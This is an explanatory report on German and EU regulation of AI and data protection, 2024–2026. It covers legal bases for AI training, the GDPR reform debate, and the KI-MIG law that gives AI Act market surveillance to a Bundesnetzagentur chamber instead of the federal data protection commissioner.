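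The participants and the BfDI agree on a plan with goals and a timetable. BfDI staff then carry out a legal assessment of the technology while the participants develop it, and the authority publishes what it has learned at the end. The first projects are in healthcare. The ReguLab's reports could therefore help a hospital or health insurer with a similar project, but they offer no quick answer to the dispute over models trained on web data.

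Ted disagreed with this whole approach. He thought regulators were trying to make past training fit the law, when they should investigate more companies and impose higher fines. The criticism applies more to the authorities that supervise the large AI developers than to the BfDI. But Specht-Riemenschneider did use what influence she had to argue for clearer rules, which might also legalise practices that Ted wanted authorities to punish.

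### New rules for AI training

The German authorities had based their Hambach Declaration on existing law, but by 12 December 2025 they wanted to change that law. The DSK's resolution *DSGVO-Reform* (2025) called for new legal bases for developing and running AI. The rules could cover scraped data, the reuse of data collected for other purposes, and memorised data in models already in use. They should set clear conditions and prohibit some practices outright. Including memorised data matters because, under Hamburg's 2024 view, a model would contain none to regulate.

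The DSK also addressed the rights to correction and erasure, which may take disproportionate effort to fulfil if an entire language model has to be retrained. The DSK said the EU should then consider substitute safeguards that have an equivalent effect or at least reduce the risk. The resolution does not specify these safeguards, so it is unclear whether an output filter would be enough. The authorities were more precise about transparency. They wanted organisations to be required to tell people expressly that an AI system processes their data, both in advance and in response to access requests.

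The European Commission had proposed its own changes in November 2025, in the Digital Omnibus package. The GDPR would state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Companies would still have to weigh this interest against those of the people concerned, who could object without giving reasons. The proposal does not solve the ministry's problem, because public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks. The DSK wanted new legal bases for public bodies as well.

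Specht-Riemenschneider had said in her 2025 speech that concrete criteria for AI training would be a good idea if the EU reopened the GDPR, and had mentioned a separate regulation on AI and data protection as one option. In the BfDI interview she supported the omnibus's aim of aligning the EU's digital laws with each other, but criticised the arguments over definitions. She would have preferred a focus on how people can regain control of their data online. She found nothing in the package about the power of large platforms, or about whether people who face too much information can consent freely.

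Opponents think the AI clause goes too far. In *Datenschützer warnen vor Pauschalerlaubnis für KI-Training*, Dachwitz (2026) reported in September that the privacy activist Max Schrems and his organisation noyb were warning against a blanket permission for AI training. They expected it to benefit mainly American companies, although its supporters present it as help for the European economy.

The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, summarised it as opening up personal data for AI training and weakening data protection. The agreement did not change the law, because the member states still have to agree on a common text with the European Parliament. Until they do, companies have to justify their training under the existing GDPR.

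### Hennemann's first statements

Moritz Hennemann presented his priorities at a press conference on 6 October 2026, a week after the Federal President appointed him. According to *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen*, he expressed "great understanding" for reforming the GDPR after ten years and hoped the reform would remove the legal uncertainty around AI training. He wanted data to flow well, "but according to rules". The headline of dpa-AFX's *Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2026) reports his view that AI also needs "stop signs". He also said there that the balance in data protection law means some processing is not allowed.

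His position on training is close to his predecessor's. Both wanted clearer rules from the legislature, and both supported innovation with limits on data use. He also agreed with her that the BfDI should take over supervising companies, provided it gets more staff.

For now, the state authorities still deal with ChatGPT. Stiftung Datenschutz's *DatenschutzWoche vom 05. Oktober 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to show personalised advertising to users in the EU who consent, based partly on profiles drawn from their current and earlier chats. In early October, the authorities of Lower Saxony and Hamburg published advice for users.

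## Who enforces the EU AI Act in Germany: the bid and its outcome, 2024–2026

Germany's data protection authorities wanted to enforce the AI Act themselves. In May 2024, the DSK published a position paper calling for the federal and state data protection authorities to become market surveillance authorities. They were already independent and already supervised AI wherever it involved personal data. At the Bundestag hearing a year earlier, Kelber had offered to take on part of this work, and he publicly supported the DSK's call in his last months in office. Specht-Riemenschneider made the same call in autumn 2024 and again in 2025.

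For most AI systems this was a political argument about which authority was best suited, but for a few sensitive areas the authorities also had a legal one.

### Article 74(8) and Article 77

Article 74(8) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems in policing, migration, asylum and border control, justice and elections, including biometric systems used for these purposes. For these systems, a member state can designate either its data protection authorities as market surveillance authorities or another authority under the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for the police and criminal justice. The conditions include complete independence for the authority and, for its members, a transparent appointment procedure, fixed terms, protection against dismissal and suitable qualifications, particularly in data protection.

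A data protection authority that does not get this role can still use Article 77, which lets authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain the documentation the AI Act requires for a high-risk system if they need it for their own work. If the documents do not show whether someone has violated those rights, these authorities can ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested. Article 77 does not let them order a correction or take a system off the market.

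### Why the government chose the Bundesnetzagentur

Germany missed the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its authorities. The government sent its bill to the Bundestag in March 2026. The explanatory notes to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) give the government's reasons for considering the BfDI for the sensitive areas and for deciding against it.

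The government feared that splitting the work would leave companies and public bodies unsure which authority was responsible, and that authorities would interpret the AI Act differently. It thought this especially likely with data protection authorities, because they concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation. AI specialists were also scarce, and two authorities would have to compete for them.

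The rest of the bill weakens the argument against splitting supervision, because it involves many authorities. BaFin, the financial regulator, supervises AI directly connected with regulated financial services. Existing product-safety authorities deal with AI in products such as medical devices, and the states supervise their own public bodies. The government defended this by pointing out that companies could keep the regulators they already knew. The Federal Police already know the BfDI, but the government saw no existing structure it could use for AI in policing.

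The point about experience is stronger, because a market surveillance authority tests products and checks technical documentation, and the Bundesnetzagentur already does this in other fields.

Specht-Riemenschneider replied in the BfDI's *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), which she submitted to the Bundestag's digital committee on 20 March. She called the government's description of data protection authorities a "problematic generalisation" and noted that the AI Act itself takes their very high level of independence as the benchmark for the most sensitive systems. She also rejected the idea that protecting fundamental rights conflicts with regulating products, since the AI Act is meant to do both. She did not, however, claim that her authority had experience of product regulation.

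### Is the chamber independent enough?

To satisfy Article 74(8), the government proposed an AI Market Surveillance Chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur. Its three members are the agency's president, who chairs it, and the two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority and may not take instructions from anyone. Agency staff answer only to the chamber's members while working for it.

The government considers this enough because it reads "authority" in Article 74(8) broadly, so that an independent unit can belong to a larger agency if nobody outside the unit can supervise or instruct it. The Federal President appoints the chamber's three members, and an existing law governs their selection and terms of office. The government also considered making the whole agency independent or creating an independent department, but preferred a chamber modelled on the agency's existing ones, which decide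 other regulatory cases.

Hamburg's data protection authority disagreed, arguing that the planned chamber does not meet the conditions of Article 74(8). The Bundesrat had similar doubts. On 27 March 2026 it asked the government to examine whether the data protection authorities could be involved in the chamber, and warned that the existing plan might lead to EU infringement proceedings against Germany. The Bundesregierung (2026) replied in three sentences that it had already examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber met the conditions.

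The chamber's members have two jobs that are hard to reconcile. The bill mentions a part of the Bundesnetzagentur that the digital ministry supervises, so the same president has to follow the ministry's line in some matters and ignore it completely in others. The Left party raised this objection in the digital committee, arguing that the overlap between the chamber and the agency's leadership probably did not meet the AI Act's requirements.

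A ban on instructions addresses direct interference, but it is less clear how well it protects the chamber from subtler pressure, such as a president's wish to stay on good terms with the ministry. The law also does not require any of the three to know about data protection. These doubts are reasonable, but they do not prove that the chamber is unlawful. The EU Court of Justice could settle the question if the European Commission took Germany to court.

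### What the BfDI asked for in March 2026

By the hearing on 23 March, Specht-Riemenschneider was no longer asking for the market surveillance role. In her written statement, she accepted the Bundesnetzagentur as the central authority and called for more influence over its decisions that involve data protection.

She was mainly concerned with two procedures in the AI Act. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority investigates a system that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and can order the company to correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the AI Act but are dangerous anyway. In both procedures, the authority may have to consider data protection. If a system for assessing asylum applications uses people's private messages, for example, the risk to their rights depends partly on whether the asylum office was allowed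 to process those messages.

For simple cases, she wanted the data protection authorities to write and update guidelines that would bind the market surveillance authorities. For complex cases that the guidelines did not cover, the market surveillance authority would have to obtain an assessment from the responsible data protection authority and take it into account. She expected this system to be quick in routine cases and to prevent contradictory decisions in difficult ones.

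She also wanted the law to confirm that data protection authorities are responsible for interpreting Article 10(5) of the AI Act. This provision lets providers of certain AI systems process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. She considered it a data protection rule because it sets out when someone may process personal data.

### The Meta ruling

Specht-Riemenschneider based her demands on the EU Court of Justice's judgment of 4 July 2023 in case C-252/21. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had prohibited Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, from combining users' data from different services and websites without their consent. The authority argued that Meta was abusing its dominant position, partly because its terms of use broke the GDPR. Meta objected that a competition authority was not entitled to apply the GDPR.

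The Court allowed the Bundeskartellamt to consider the GDPR where necessary to establish an abuse of market power, but required it to cooperate in good faith with the data protection authorities. If one of those authorities or a court had already ruled on the same or similar conduct, the Bundeskartellamt could not contradict that decision, though it could draw its own conclusions under competition law. It had to consult the data protection authority if it was unsure or if that authority was already investigating, and where necessary wait for its decision. If it received no answer within a reasonable time, it could continue alone.

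The BfDI's statement applies the same reasoning to market surveillance authorities, which may also have to assess data protection during other work. This is plausible because the duty to cooperate in good faith comes from the EU treaties and is not limited to competition law. The judgment is therefore quite good support for her demand for mandatory involvement in complex cases.

The judgment offers less support for binding guidelines. The Court considered decisions about specific conduct by one company, and did not give data protection authorities the power to issue general rules for other regulators. Parliament could have created that power, but the judgment did not require it to.

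### How the bill became law

The Greens included two of her demands among the 21 points of a motion for the digital committee's final meeting on 10 June. They called for binding guidelines, in wording taken almost entirely from the BfDI's statement, and for clear responsibility for Article 10(5). They also wanted a more independent chamber. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) records that the governing CDU/CSU and SPD, together with the far-right AfD, rejected the motion, while the Greens and the Left voted for it.

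The committee then approved the bill with the votes of the CDU/CSU and SPD. The committee added training and advice for other authorities, a federal-state committee on AI and an earlier evaluation, but left the clause on cooperation with data protection authorities unchanged. The Bundestag passed the bill on 11 June, and the Bundesrat cleared it on 10 July despite its earlier doubts about the chamber. The law, known as the KI-MIG, has been in force since 29 July.

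### What the BfDI got

The final text of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, makes the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority wherever the law does not name another. Section 2(5) assigns the sensitive high-risk systems to the chamber, and section 4 sets out its membership and independence. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year, starting with a report on 2026.

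The BfDI's position looks like this:

| What the BfDI wanted | What the KI-MIG provides |
|---|---|
| Binding data protection guidelines | No such guidelines. Under section 9(4), market surveillance authorities must "involve" data protection authorities when a case affects their responsibilities |
| A mandatory data protection assessment in complex cases | No special procedure. Under section 9(2), the authorities must tell each other about measures they plan to take |
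| Clear responsibility for Article 10(5) | No rule |
| A role in the AI Act's sandboxes, already in the draft | Under section 13(2), the Bundesnetzagentur must involve the data protection authority, which itself assesses whether a project meets the conditions of Article 59 for reusing personal data |

Section 9(4) is the most important of these rules, but it does not specify when the Bundesnetzagentur must involve the BfDI, how long the BfDI has to respond, or whether its opinion has any effect. An email asking for comments might be enough. The government could have been more precise, as it was for the sandboxes, where the data protection authority makes its own decision. The BfDI noted that the bill's explanatory notes also give data protection authorities the final decision on data protection guides produced in the sandboxes.

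The government did expect the two authorities to work closely together. It estimated that the BfDI would need 4.6 additional senior posts, at a total cost of about €1 million a year, for regular exchanges with the Bundesnetzagentur, joint guidelines and discussions of complex cases. This comes close to what Specht-Riemenschneider wanted, but the guidelines would be joint and non-binding. The government estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur itself would need 43 posts. The actual number of posts at both authorities depends on later budgets.

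Section 19 requires the government to evaluate the new structure within 18 months and again within three years, consulting the data protection authorities both times. If cooperation has gone badly, the BfDI can use the evaluations to ask again for binding rules.

### When the high-risk rules apply

The first evaluation may come too early to show much. When the government wrote its bill, most of the rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, the EU postponed them as part of the Digital Omnibus. The rules for the areas that concern the chamber, such as policing and migration, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already subject to EU safety law apply from 2 August 2028.

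The government must complete its first evaluation by the end of January 2028, when the chamber will have been able to enforce the high-risk rules for less than two months. Until December 2027, the BfDI has more rules to enforce against a federal authority's high-risk system than the chamber does, because data protection law already applies.

### An example: face recognition at railway stations

Suppose that in 2028 the Federal Police start using software that compares images from station cameras with photos of wanted people after a crime.

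The chamber is responsible for the product, so it can check whether the provider tested the software properly, whether the software is accurate enough, whether the documentation is complete and whether police officers can override the results. Where the AI Act requires an outside assessment before the police put such a system into service, the Bundesnetzagentur carries out that assessment too. It may therefore have to supervise a product it has approved. The BfDI would have faced the same problem if it had won the role.

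The BfDI supervises the data processing. Its staff can ask which law allows the police to search the images, whose photos are in the database, how long the police keep the results and what happens to the data of passengers who merely walked past the camera. They can also examine individual searches, whereas section 4(5) bars the chamber from reviewing whether an order for a particular search was lawful. The chamber may check that the police documented the search, but the courts decide whether the police were allowed to carry it out.

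The two authorities can reach different conclusions. If the chamber finds that the software misidentifies too many people, it can order corrections or have the system withdrawn, even if the BfDI has no objection to the data processing. Before doing either, it must let the Federal Ministry of the Interior, which oversees the police, comment. The law allows the chamber to skip this step in an emergency for other public bodies, but not for law enforcement. The chamber cannot fine the police.

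The case is harder if the software works well but the BfDI concludes that no law allows the police to search the images. The chamber's approval does not make the searches lawful, because the AI Act does not replace the legal basis that data protection law requires. But police work of this kind falls outside the GDPR, so the BfDI can only warn or object, and the police can continue, unless the law on the Federal Police gives the BfDI stronger powers.

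The BfDI could then turn to the chamber. Under Article 82, the chamber can order measures against a system that meets the AI Act's requirements but still endangers fundamental rights. It must first consult the authorities responsible for those rights but does not have to agree with them. The KI-MIG has no procedure for resolving such a disagreement, so the question might reach a court only when a passenger sues the police. Binding guidelines would have helped by requiring the chamber to accept the BfDI's interpretation of data protection law when it assessed the risk.

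If a state's police used the same software, neither authority would be responsible. Under section 2(6), each state names the market surveillance authority for its own public bodies, and Article 74(8) applies there too. A state can therefore still give its data protection commissioner the role that the BfDI did not get.

### The other route: supervising companies

Even if its bid had fully succeeded, the BfDI would not have gained power over the models behind ChatGPT, because the European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, through its AI Office. The BfDI would have to become responsible for AI companies under the GDPR to gain more influence over them.

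In their 2025 coalition agreement, the CDU/CSU and SPD set out a plan to concentrate data protection supervision of the private sector, now divided among the states, at the BfDI. A company with offices in several states could then rely on a single German interpretation of the GDPR. Specht-Riemenschneider and Hennemann have supported the plan.

The change would matter most for German companies. The BfDI could investigate a German developer that trains a language model on personal data, order it to stop and impose a fine. It would have the same powers over the machine-building company in Cologne that uses a chatbot for customer letters. The Irish authority would still be the lead authority for OpenAI, but the BfDI would handle complaints from people in Germany and could itself object to Ireland's draft decisions.

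The states oppose the plan, which would take away most of their authorities' work with companies. Under the Hesse proposals, the DSK would make binding decisions by majority. This would also give companies the same answer everywhere in Germany, and the state authorities could go on supervising them.
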